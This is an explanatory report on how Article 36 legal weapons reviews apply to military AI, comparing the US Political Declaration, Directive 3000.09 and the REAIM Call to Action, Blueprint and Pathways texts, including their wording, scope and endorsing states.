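# Legal reviews of military AI in the US Political Declaration and the REAIM summit texts

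## What is a legal review, and which texts ask for one for military AI?

A legal review, also called a weapons review, is a state's own assessment of whether its armed forces could lawfully use a particular weapon, or a particular way of fighting, in war. Ideally, the state completes it before buying or fielding the weapon. The main standard is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, which US documents also call the law of war or the law of armed conflict. The practice is much older than military AI. Sweden and the United States had formal procedures by 1974. Since 2023, groups of states have issued four non-binding texts on the responsible military use of AI, and the legal review is one of the safeguards that diplomats have tried to extend to military AI.

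The treaty basis for legal reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. A state that has joined the Protocol must determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. Means are the tools of war, and methods are the ways of using them. The duty arises during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of the weapon, means or method. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, reproduces the article in its online casebook.

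### Who reviews, what they review, and when

Governments choose who reviews their weapons. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), the ICRC's handbook on the subject, compared the six national procedures that governments had made available by then. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used a standing committee. Australia and the United States gave the job to a single senior military lawyer, who consults specialists. In the US, this is the Judge Advocate General (the chief legal officer) of the service acquiring the weapon. The handbook recommends drawing on doctors, engineers and environmental experts under either arrangement, because much of the evidence is not legal.

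The words "study, development, acquisition or adoption" cover the whole process of bringing a weapon into service. A state that builds its own weapons should review them at the design stage, during development and prototype testing, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons should finish its review before it signs the purchase agreement, and it cannot rely solely on the conclusions of the manufacturer or another government. A state should review a weapon again when it modifies it, and may need to do so when it joins a new treaty. One reason to start early is to avoid spending money on years of procurement for a weapon that turns out to be illegal and cannot be used.

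It is less clear which software the duty covers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) uses a common definition of a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Under that definition, a decision-support system (software that gives commanders information or recommendations but does not itself apply force) needs a review if it helps them choose targets. Buchan's examples are three systems that Israel has used in its war with Hamas: Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups; Where's Daddy?, which tracks targets to their homes; and Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures. He would require a review of all three even though humans make the final decision. Software for mapping terrain or navigating a ship would not need one. Buchan notes that the United States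 reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a targeting aid that he thinks needs a review could go unreviewed there unless it is an integral part of a weapon.

### The questions a reviewer asks

Reviewers first check whether a treaty that the state has joined, or customary law (unwritten law that arises from the consistent practice of states), specifically prohibits the weapon or restricts its use. Poison and chemical and biological weapons fail this check. Two states can reach different answers about the same weapon because a treaty such as the 1997 one against anti-personnel mines binds only the states that joined it.

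If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The evidence includes the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism and the size of the area the weapon affects. A separate rule protects combatants from weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. To apply it, the reviewer weighs the expected wounds, the death rate and the prospects of treatment in the field against the military purpose. The Protocol also prohibits means of warfare that would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

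Lawyers disagree about what to do when these rules don't settle the question. Lawand and colleagues say the reviewer should turn to the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases treaties don't cover. The clause could bar weapons that choose human targets without a person deciding, if it is read as a separate test. Buchan thinks state practice does not support that reading and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

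A weapon that passes all of this may still be unlawful in some settings. One with a very wide blast radius might be acceptable in open desert but hard to use legally against a target in a town. The reviewer can then ask for design changes or approve the weapon with conditions, which commanders receive in their rules of engagement. Buchan describes a hypothetical autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians reliably at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less reliably at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The sensible outcome is to instruct commanders on when they may use it. The reviewer has to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

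### What Article 36 leaves open

The article does not prescribe how to conduct a review, including who must sit on the review body, what tests they must see or how sure they must be. It also does not oblige a state to publish its findings or show them to anyone else. Lawand and colleagues argue that parties must at least share their review *procedures* with one another, because Article 84 of the Protocol requires them to exchange the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, describes even this sharing as voluntary and adds that no international body oversees compliance. During the drafting of the Protocol, some governments proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons. The idea found little support, and national reviews were the result, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal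 Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

States still disagree about whether legal reviews need further common guidance or should remain at each state's discretion. Boulanin reports in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* that delegations repeated this old argument in the 2023 talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms.

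Compliance appears to be poor. The ICRC handbook listed nine states with a review mechanism in 2006: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, later found at least twenty. She added Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland after interviewing officials there, and Argentina, Denmark, Mexico, Russia, Italy, Finland and Israel based on their official statements. Her total is therefore rather uncertain, since a government's statement that it complies with Article 36 is weaker evidence than a published procedure. Buchan's 2026 article still gives a figure of fewer than 20, but it comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, published in July 2019. The Protocol had 174 parties when Jevglevskaja wrote. Two of her twenty states, Israel and the United States,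 are not parties, so only about one party in ten had a review process that she could identify. Others may have undisclosed processes, or may rely on their suppliers' reviews, a practice the ICRC handbook rules out.

### Do states outside the Protocol have to review?

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not apply to it as a treaty obligation. It still reviews weapons under Department of Defense policy, but has stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which would apply whether or not a state had joined the treaty. Israel, also not a party to the Protocol, has praised legal reviews as the best way for a state to make sure that its weapons are lawful, but has not accepted that it has a duty to conduct them.

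There are three main arguments for the other view, that every state has a legal duty to review its weapons. Lawand and colleagues make the simplest one. No state may use illegal weapons, so any state that takes this rule seriously has to check whether its weapons are legal. They say only that the requirement "arguably" applies to all states, and their argument is stronger as a reason why a review is prudent than as proof of a separate legal duty.

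A second argument is that customary law requires legal reviews. More than 170 states have accepted Article 36, and some lawyers trace the idea to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed small explosive projectiles. Buchan finds this argument weak because few parties seem to conduct the reviews the article requires, and the two non-party states known to conduct them have avoided calling them a customary obligation. The 1868 precedent is also weaker than he allows, since the signatories only reserved the right to reach an understanding about future weapons and did not undertake to examine their own.

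The third argument rests on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the Conventions. The ICRC derives a duty to review weapons from this article, and Buchan agrees, but he considers the duty narrower than the one in Article 36. He says it applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield and concerns only IHL, whereas Article 36 applies from the study stage and covers all international law that binds the state. Article 1 is probably the strongest ground for a general duty, but even if every government accepted it, a state outside the Protocol could lawfully leave its review until late in development.

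### Why AI makes reviews harder

A reviewer has to foresee what a weapon will do, and AI makes that difficult. The behaviour of a system that has learned from data depends on the data and the setting, so gaps or biases in its training may show only in an unfamiliar environment. Developers often cannot explain why a system produced a given output, and Buchan warns that without an explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy can also exploit the system, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Goussac and Liivoja observe in their Lieber Institute article that buying military AI is more like buying a service than buying goods, with repeated changes after delivery, while the traditional review assumes a fairly stable product and a linear procurement process. The manufacturer may hold most of the performance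 data, and contracts or trade secrets can keep it from the state's lawyers. Those lawyers need test results they can interpret: how often the system errs, in which conditions, and whether the tests resembled the place where soldiers will use it. If the engineers cannot supply these, Buchan expects reviewers to impose strict conditions, such as defensive use only or direct human control at all times, or to refuse approval.

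Views differ on when a changed system needs a new review. Buchan would require one after a material change, such as turning software that passively defends a state's own networks into software that pursues an attacker onto other networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives, including while in service. Damian Copeland, in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, similarly divides the work into three stages: advice to designers, a decision on legality before use, and monitoring during use. Buchan's test takes less work, but someone still has to retest a learning system to find out whether an update was material, so the two positions are closer than they look.

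### The four texts, and what a non-binding text can do

Three of the four texts are outcome documents of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The fourth is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative.

| Text | Date | Place | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | February 2023 | The Hague | Netherlands, with South Korea |
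| Political Declaration | February 2023; revised November 2023 | Launched at the summit in The Hague | United States |
| Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, as host |
| Pathways to Action | February 2026 | A Coruña | Spain, as host |

The Call to Action and the Declaration appeared at the same meeting, on 15 and 16 February 2023. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* points out that neither mentions the other. The Call to Action was broad and cautious, and 57 states backed it, including China. The Declaration was more specific, and its first version already included legal reviews among its guidelines. The Blueprint also refers to legal reviews.

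These texts are non-binding, so a state that endorses one makes a political promise but takes on no legal obligation. If the state then carries out no reviews, it breaks that promise, but ignoring the text does not itself violate international law or give other states a treaty claim. Endorsement also does not turn the US policy of reviewing weapons into a treaty duty or release a party to the Protocol from Article 36.

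A non-binding text can still be useful. Governments can agree on it without settling the long dispute over a treaty on autonomous weapons, and they can include AI tools that may not count as weapons, means or methods of warfare. It also keeps the subject on the diplomatic agenda and gives officials at home something to cite when they propose new procedures. The United States preferred this form. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, explains that a non-binding approach leaves militaries flexibility and implies that existing law is adequate for AI. Campaigners for a treaty objected to this, and an official of the Stop Killer Robots coalition called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

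Whether a political promise changes anything depends on what ministries do afterwards, and outsiders may struggle to find out what they did. One comparison is the separate declaration on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas that states adopted in Dublin in 2022. Three years later, the Explosive Weapons Monitor (2025) reported that just over a third of the endorsing states had answered that year's survey on how they were carrying it out. The rest may have acted on the declaration without replying, but it gave nobody the power to make them reply.

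## What does the Political Declaration say about legal reviews?

The November 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* mentions legal reviews once, in paragraph B, the second of its ten lettered measures. It says that, through "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", states should ensure that their forces will use military AI in line with each state's obligations under international law, and under international humanitarian law (IHL) above all. States should also consider how AI could help them apply IHL and protect civilians.

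The most detailed guide to this wording is Steene and Jenks's paragraph-by-paragraph commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, the senior law-of-war adviser to the US Army's Judge Advocate General, did not. They wrote partly to promote the Declaration, and their reading does not bind the other endorsing states.

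### The wording of paragraph B

"Should" makes the measure a recommendation. At the end of the Declaration, however, the endorsing states undertake that they "will" implement the measures.

The phrase "appropriate steps" lets each state choose its safeguards, and "such as" makes the legal review one example. Steene and Jenks give two others, training in the law of armed conflict and mechanisms for reporting violations of it. Paragraph B sets no deadline for any of these and does not specify who should carry them out.

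"Military AI capabilities" is a very broad term that covers decision support and intelligence processing, but also software for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. Steene and Jenks stress that it is not a euphemism for autonomous weapons.

The phrase "will be used" emphasizes what forces do with a system once they have it, which helps explain why training counts as a suitable step. Even a well-designed targeting aid can contribute to unlawful attacks if the operator accepts every suggestion without checking it.

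The phrase "respective obligations" reflects that states have joined different treaties, so each endorsing state assesses its systems against the law that already binds it. These obligations extend beyond IHL, so human rights law can matter too, for example when soldiers use an AI surveillance tool outside a battle.

### What changed between February and November 2023

The first version, issued in February, was slightly stricter. It called for "effective steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure that military AI capabilities "will only be used" in line with international law, as reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The November version changed "effective" to "appropriate", dropped "only", and added the sentence about using AI to protect civilians.

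Replacing "effective" with "appropriate" matters more than removing "only". An effective step has to achieve its purpose, so a review that missed an obvious flaw would fall short. Under the new wording, a state could defend a sensible precaution that failed, as long as it suited the system and its risks. Removing "only" makes little logical difference, since a state that ensures lawful use has also ruled out unlawful use. But the word made that exclusion explicit, and removing it leaves slightly more room to argue that generally lawful use is enough.

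Steene and Jenks do not explain either change, so the motive can only be inferred. The United States may have softened the text to attract endorsements. Other demanding passages were removed at the same time, including a guideline on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a call for states to publish their AI principles and a reference to exports of military AI.

The drafters may also have wanted the safeguard to match the risk. Steene and Jenks give that reason for the word "appropriate" in the paragraph on testing, since systems whose failures would be more dangerous need more rigorous tests. The drafters did not remove "effective" language everywhere. The February text asked senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems, and the November text asks them to do so "effectively and appropriately".

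### Does "such as" make reviews optional?

On a plain reading, the Declaration names legal reviews as a safeguard but doesn't ask states to conduct them. A state that trains its soldiers and investigates reported violations, but never conducts a legal review of a system, could claim to have followed paragraph B.

The Declaration's loose wording on legal reviews lets states with different treaty duties endorse the same sentence. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons anyway, while the United States accepts no such duty. This difference helps explain the wording but is a weaker justification for it, because a non-binding text could have recommended reviews to every state, just as it recommends testing, without changing anyone's treaty duties.

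Many of the systems the Declaration covers are not weapons, and a full weapons review of payroll software, for example, would waste lawyers' time. The drafters therefore had good reason to use flexible wording rather than demand the same review for everything. But this does little to justify leaving reviews optional for weapons and targeting software, which the drafters could have covered in a separate sentence.

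The objection therefore holds for the systems that matter most. The alternatives Steene and Jenks mention are also poor substitutes for a review. Training teaches soldiers the rules but does not establish whether a particular system can comply with them, and a reporting mechanism helps mainly after something has gone wrong. Still, the legal review is the only step that paragraph B names, so other governments have a reason to ask an endorsing state that doesn't conduct reviews what it does instead.

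### How the scope compares with Article 36

The Declaration covers more kinds of software than Article 36 but asks for less.

| | Article 36 | Paragraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Who it applies to | Parties to Additional Protocol I | Endorsing states |
| What it covers | New weapons, means and methods of warfare, with or without AI | All military AI capabilities, including those already in service |
| What the state should do | Determine whether use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Take appropriate steps to ensure lawful use |
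| When | During study, development, acquisition or adoption | At relevant stages of the life cycle |
| Force | Legal obligation | Political promise |

A new rifle without software falls only under Article 36, and an AI tool for promotions falls only under the Declaration. An AI-guided missile falls under both. The difficult cases are systems that influence an attack without carrying it out.

A decision-support system might combine drone video with intercepted calls to give a commander a ranked list of possible targets. An officer would choose from the list, and a separate weapon would carry out the strike. Such tools are becoming more important. In April 2026, the US military approved a new targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou,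 2026).

Under Article 36, a party must first decide whether the system is a means or method of warfare. It qualifies under Buchan's test because it helps the force choose targets. The reviewer would then ask how often the software lists civilians by mistake, what information it relies on and whether officers have enough time to check each entry. The reviewer might approve it on condition that officers confirm every target from a second source. A government with a narrower view of "means" could decide that no review is necessary, but its commanders would still have to obey IHL in every attack.

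Paragraph B has no such threshold. The ranking system is a military AI capability, so an endorsing state should take steps to ensure its lawful use. But the state could choose training alone. It might teach officers about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without thinking. That would help them question a strange ranking, but it would not reveal that the software treats every man who phones a known fighter as a fighter himself. A lawyer has to examine the criteria with the engineers to find that out, as in a legal review. Paragraph B covers the system more reliably than Article 36 does, but it does not guarantee that anyone makes this check.

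### Legal review, senior oversight and testing

The Declaration deals with senior oversight and testing separately from legal reviews. Under paragraph C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications", which include but are not limited to weapons. Under paragraph I, states should test the safety, security and effectiveness of their systems throughout the systems' lives. If a system continues to learn, states should also monitor it to check that critical safety features have not degraded.

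A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. The ranking software might perform as its designers intended in every test, yet fail a legal review because they gave it an unlawful definition of a fighter. A senior official might reject a lawful and accurate system because it could escalate a conflict. The lawyer needs the test results, and the senior official needs the lawyer's opinion. But a senior official's approval is evidence of a legal review only if national rules require the review first.

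### The review rules in US Directive 3000.09

US rules do require a legal review for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the United States launched the Declaration. Steene and Jenks cite the directive's senior-level reviews as an example of the oversight in paragraph C of the Declaration.

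The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. When the military services and other Pentagon bodies plan to buy or modify either kind, they must ensure that it undergoes a legal review. The review must address all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

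Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before formal development, the officials verify that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they verify that a legal review of the weapon is complete. The lawyers coordinate with the department's General Counsel for both reviews. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment can trigger a new senior review.

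Several categories of weapons are exempt from the senior review but not from the legal review. They include semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those that protect a base against incoming missiles. The directive only determines which weapons need the senior review. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes a widespread misperception that it bans certain weapons.

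The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises this as a loophole. The waiver covers the senior approvals and their accompanying checks, including the check that a legal review has taken place. The waiver provision does not mention the general duty to conduct legal reviews, which is in another part of the directive. As the directive is written, a weapon that skips the senior review still needs a legal review, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that it happened.

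The directive might not cover the target-ranking system, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that alert an operator to potential targets or prioritise selected ones. The same ranking software could therefore need a legal review under the directive when it is part of an armed drone, but not when it runs on a computer at headquarters. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed narrowing this gap. Its version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

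Outsiders cannot easily tell how the rules work in practice. Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still disclosing little about how it had applied the directive. Congress required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a later provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, adds legal reviews to those reports. It also requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons. The provision gives lawmakers more information about the reviews, but it does not require the Pentagon to publish them or share them with other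 endorsing states.

### Do the US rules still stand in 2026?

The directive was still current policy in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described its review process. On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required annual reviews of the directive after that.

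The memorandum does not mention legal reviews. It calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI systems that comply with applicable law. The Pentagon could cite it to support either lighter or unchanged review rules. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the secretary that a hurried update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also asked how the new directive would deal with faulty targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

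In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official responded to such concerns by saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That overstates the directive's 2023 text, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further human action.

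The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The memorandum ordered an update but did not cancel the existing directive, so as far as the public record shows, the January 2023 rules remain in force. A new version would not necessarily end legal reviews, because the procedures for them are in two other Pentagon directives, on acquisition and the law of war. Those could also change, since the memorandum requires the department to bring all its relevant policies into line.

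### Who endorsed the Declaration

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of states endorsing the declaration on 1 November 2023. Steene and Jenks put the number at 32, while DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* gives 31, probably because only the higher figure includes the United States. On 13 November, the State Department announced that 45 foreign governments had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration, as reported in Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*. There were 54 endorsing states by their first plenary in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). That figure comes from a law firm's summary rather than an official list, and other states may have joined since.

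Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that the early supporters included Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. Jevglevskaja had already identified seven of these ten as having a review process. For those seven, the main question under paragraph B is whether to extend existing reviews to software that is not a weapon. Japan, Singapore and South Korea were not on her list, so the Declaration could make more difference there, unless they already had procedures that she did not find.

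China and Russia were the most notable absentees from the list of endorsing states in November 2023. Israel and Ukraine were also missing at the start of that month. DailyAI suggested that Israel and Ukraine had stayed out because they were using AI in their wars, and that China and Russia may have objected more to the Declaration's American authorship than to its content. It offered no supporting statement from any of the four governments. China's backing of the broader Call to Action in The Hague that February is at least consistent with the suggestion about China.

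## What do the REAIM texts say about legal reviews?

The Call to Action, the one summit text that China supported, does not mention legal reviews. The Blueprint for Action encouraged the development of review procedures in 2024, and the Pathways to Action asked states to conduct reviews in 2026. The Pathways have the firmest wording but the fewest endorsements, and neither China nor the United States has endorsed them.

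### The Call to Action (2023)

The introduction to REAIM's Call to Action stresses that armed forces should use AI "in full accordance with international legal obligations". In paragraph 6, the supporters promise to work to keep humans "responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI". Paragraph 19 invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. A state could include legal reviews in any of these or leave them out.

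The two provisions closest to a legal review concern risk and do not replace one. Paragraph 7 recognises a need to assess the risks of different AI techniques in different military contexts. Paragraph 8 warns that adopting AI without enough research, testing and assurance could cause inadvertent harm.

The idea of legal reviews was already circulating in The Hague through the US Declaration. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), describes the REAIM Call to Action as very broad and concerned mainly with encouraging further dialogue. A specific legal procedure would have been out of place in such a text.

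### The Blueprint for Action (2024)

The summit texts first mention legal reviews in paragraph 11 of the Blueprint, which REAIM (2024) adopted in Seoul. The paragraph encourages "the development of effective legal review procedures", along with confidence-building measures, steps to reduce risk and the exchange of good practice.

The Blueprint's numbered paragraphs follow an opening line that invites states, companies, universities and others to act on them, so paragraph 11 only invites them to encourage the development of review procedures. A state could do this by speaking in favour of reviews at a conference, without setting up a procedure of its own or applying an existing one to any AI system. The paragraph's strongest word is "effective", which the United States had removed from the Declaration ten months earlier. The word was easier to accept in the Blueprint, where it describes procedures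 that states might develop rather than steps they undertake to take.

Paragraph 11 does not specify which systems states should review, when they should do it or what standard they should apply. It doesn't mention weapons or Article 36. Other paragraphs fill some of these gaps:

- Paragraph 7 affirms that states must develop, deploy and use military AI in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law where they apply. A reviewer could take the legal standard from there.
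- Paragraph 4 picks out weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as deserving particular attention. This would have made a sensible list of systems to review, but paragraph 11 does not refer to it.
- Paragraph 10 mentions rigorous testing, national oversight and continuous monitoring, which would supply much of a reviewer's evidence. However, the endorsing states commit only to further discussion of such measures.

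The target-ranking software described earlier would count as decision support for combat, and a state would have to use it lawfully. But the Blueprint does not call for the state's lawyers to examine the software before commanders rely on it.

RSIS ranks legal reviews among the Blueprint's three most important points, along with human control over nuclear weapons and the governance of data. It mainly criticizes the Blueprint for giving no guidance on implementation and creating no institution to help with it. RSIS adds that few countries have the capacity to review new weapons, and that reviewers cannot isolate and count AI as they would a missile, because it is a general-purpose technology. It suggests that the summit's co-hosts each lead a working group on one issue, and that endorsing states pay for the work. It also expects difficulties in Southeast Asia, where governments prefer not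 to interfere in one another's internal affairs.

The criticism is fair, but missing guidance is only part of the problem. The ICRC handbook has been available since 2006, and few parties to the Protocol seem to have acted on it. Money and trained lawyers would probably help more than another set of principles.

### The Global Commission's advice (2025)

At the Hague summit, the Government of the Netherlands announced a Global Commission (GC REAIM) to work out how states could develop and use military AI responsibly. The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), five months before the third summit. None of the report's five core recommendations explicitly mentions legal reviews. The third comes closest, calling for national policies that include mechanisms for "ethical and legal evaluation".

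In its more detailed recommendations, GC REAIM takes the view that Article 36 reviews apply to AI systems that are means or methods of warfare. For military AI in general, it recommends that legal experts join the initial planning and that states regularly evaluate the legal requirements.

The commission also recommends legal audits after a system enters service, to take account of new court decisions, emerging norms and newly ratified treaties. This goes beyond Buchan's test of material change, since a state might need an audit even if its software had not changed. For systems that learn in use, the commission separately recommends more frequent testing, with checks after significant updates.

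The commission's most critical point is that legal weapons reviews "alone may be insufficient" because industry now plays a larger part in developing military technology. By the time a state's lawyers see a product, the company may already have made the design choices that determine whether soldiers can use it lawfully. The commission therefore encourages states to use procurement and contracts to make companies show early that they have reduced the risks. For example, before paying for a prototype of the target-ranking software, a ministry could require the developer to explain how the software identifies a fighter.

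GC REAIM also recommends keeping records of training data, model settings, software patches and human interventions, partly to support legal assessment. In its guidance for militaries, it asks them to provide relevant documentation, "including the legal reviews". It encourages secure channels for operators to report misuse or malfunction in the same item, so this seems to mean access within the armed forces and not publication. That access would still be useful because an operator who has seen the review knows which conditions the lawyers attached.

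This guidance is better than the Blueprint's, but it is not a model procedure. A ministry with no existing review process would still have to decide who conducts the review and how much evidence is enough.

### The Pathways to Action (2026)

Paragraph 16 of REAIM's Pathways to Action asks states to "conduct legal reviews" of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare, in line with their international obligations and their own laws and procedures.

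| | Declaration, paragraph B | Blueprint, paragraph 11 | Pathways, paragraph 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews | Encourage the development of effective review procedures | Conduct legal reviews |
| Systems | All military AI capabilities | Not specified | AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| Timing | Relevant stages of the life cycle | Not specified | Not specified |
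| Legal standard | Each state's obligations under international law | Not specified | Applicable international obligations, national laws and procedures |

The word "conduct" is firmer than any wording in the earlier texts. Under the Declaration, a state could offer training instead of a review, but under paragraph 16 it cannot. Still, the Pathways only "invite" states and others to follow their recommendations, whereas the states endorsing the Declaration say that they will implement its measures.

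Paragraph 16 is narrower in scope than the Declaration because it uses the categories of Article 36. It excludes payroll software, which matters little, but it could also exclude the target-ranking software, depending on how a government defines a means of warfare. The paragraph is broader than Article 36 in one respect, since it omits the word "new" and could therefore cover weapons already in service. But a state could argue that its existing obligations and procedures require reviews only of new weapons.

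Other paragraphs cover some of what paragraph 16 leaves out. Paragraph 12 says that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it. Paragraph 14 asks states to consider risk assessments, including of legal risks, before deployment, and to update them as systems and operating environments change. Paragraph 14 applies to AI-enabled military systems generally, so it would cover the ranking software even if a government decided that the software was not a means of warfare. However, it asks states only to consider these assessments, and an assessment of legal risk need not end in a decision on whether use is lawful.

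Paragraph 15 would help the reviewer more directly. It promotes robust testing and calls on states to link each system to the defined uses they have tested it for. If engineers had tested the ranking software only on vehicles in open country, a reviewer could approve it for that use but not for ranking people in a city.

The Pathways take note of the Global Commission's report and adopt its ideas of responsibility by design and audit trails, but not its proposal for legal audits after deployment or its warning that weapons reviews may not be enough. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds only two of the commission's five core recommendations in the Pathways. The missing three concern a binding agreement on nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue, and a network of experts, which could have helped states with little experience of legal reviews.

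### Who endorsed the summit texts

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action | 61 at the summit, later 63 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

Press reports put support for each of the first two texts at about 60 states. GC REAIM counts 58 for the Call, one more than the count published soon after the Hague summit. Courthouse News reported that twenty other states at that summit had not signed by its last day, for unclear reasons. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) lists 61 for the Blueprint and says that more than 90 states sent representatives. A year later, GC REAIM counted 63 for the Blueprint.

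The Pathways had far fewer signatories at first. On the last day of the summit, 35 of the 85 states attending signed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 by 26 February. The undated official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, including Japan, Pakistan, Turkey, Ukraine and most of the European Union.

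Nearly all of the 45 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, so paragraph 16 largely repeats their existing duty under Article 36. Pakistan, Singapore and Turkey are not parties. They could read the paragraph as a request to conduct reviews under national procedures, or as adding nothing because Article 36 does not bind them.

Repeating the duty could still be useful. Only 14 of the 45 states are among the twenty in which Jevglevskaja found a review process. Some of the other 31 may have procedures she did not find. Officials in any state without them can now cite a recent political promise as well as a treaty provision from 1977.

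### Why China and the United States stayed out

China was one of roughly 30 states that did not back the Blueprint, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others in Seoul*. Russia did not attend because the organisers had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* explained.

Press coverage suggested that China's objection concerned nuclear weapons. Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint calls for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on their use. Fortune (2024) mentioned China's refusal alongside this clause. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* linked it to China's earlier refusal to make a commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, which the White House had disclosed. GZERO inferred this link from China's record, not from an explanation by Beijing.

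This inference is plausible, but two months after the Seoul summit, the Chinese and US leaders agreed that humans and not AI should make decisions on using nuclear weapons. China may therefore have accepted the basic principle but disliked the wider wording of paragraph 5. "Informing" a decision could include analyzing satellite images or warning data long before anyone considers a launch.

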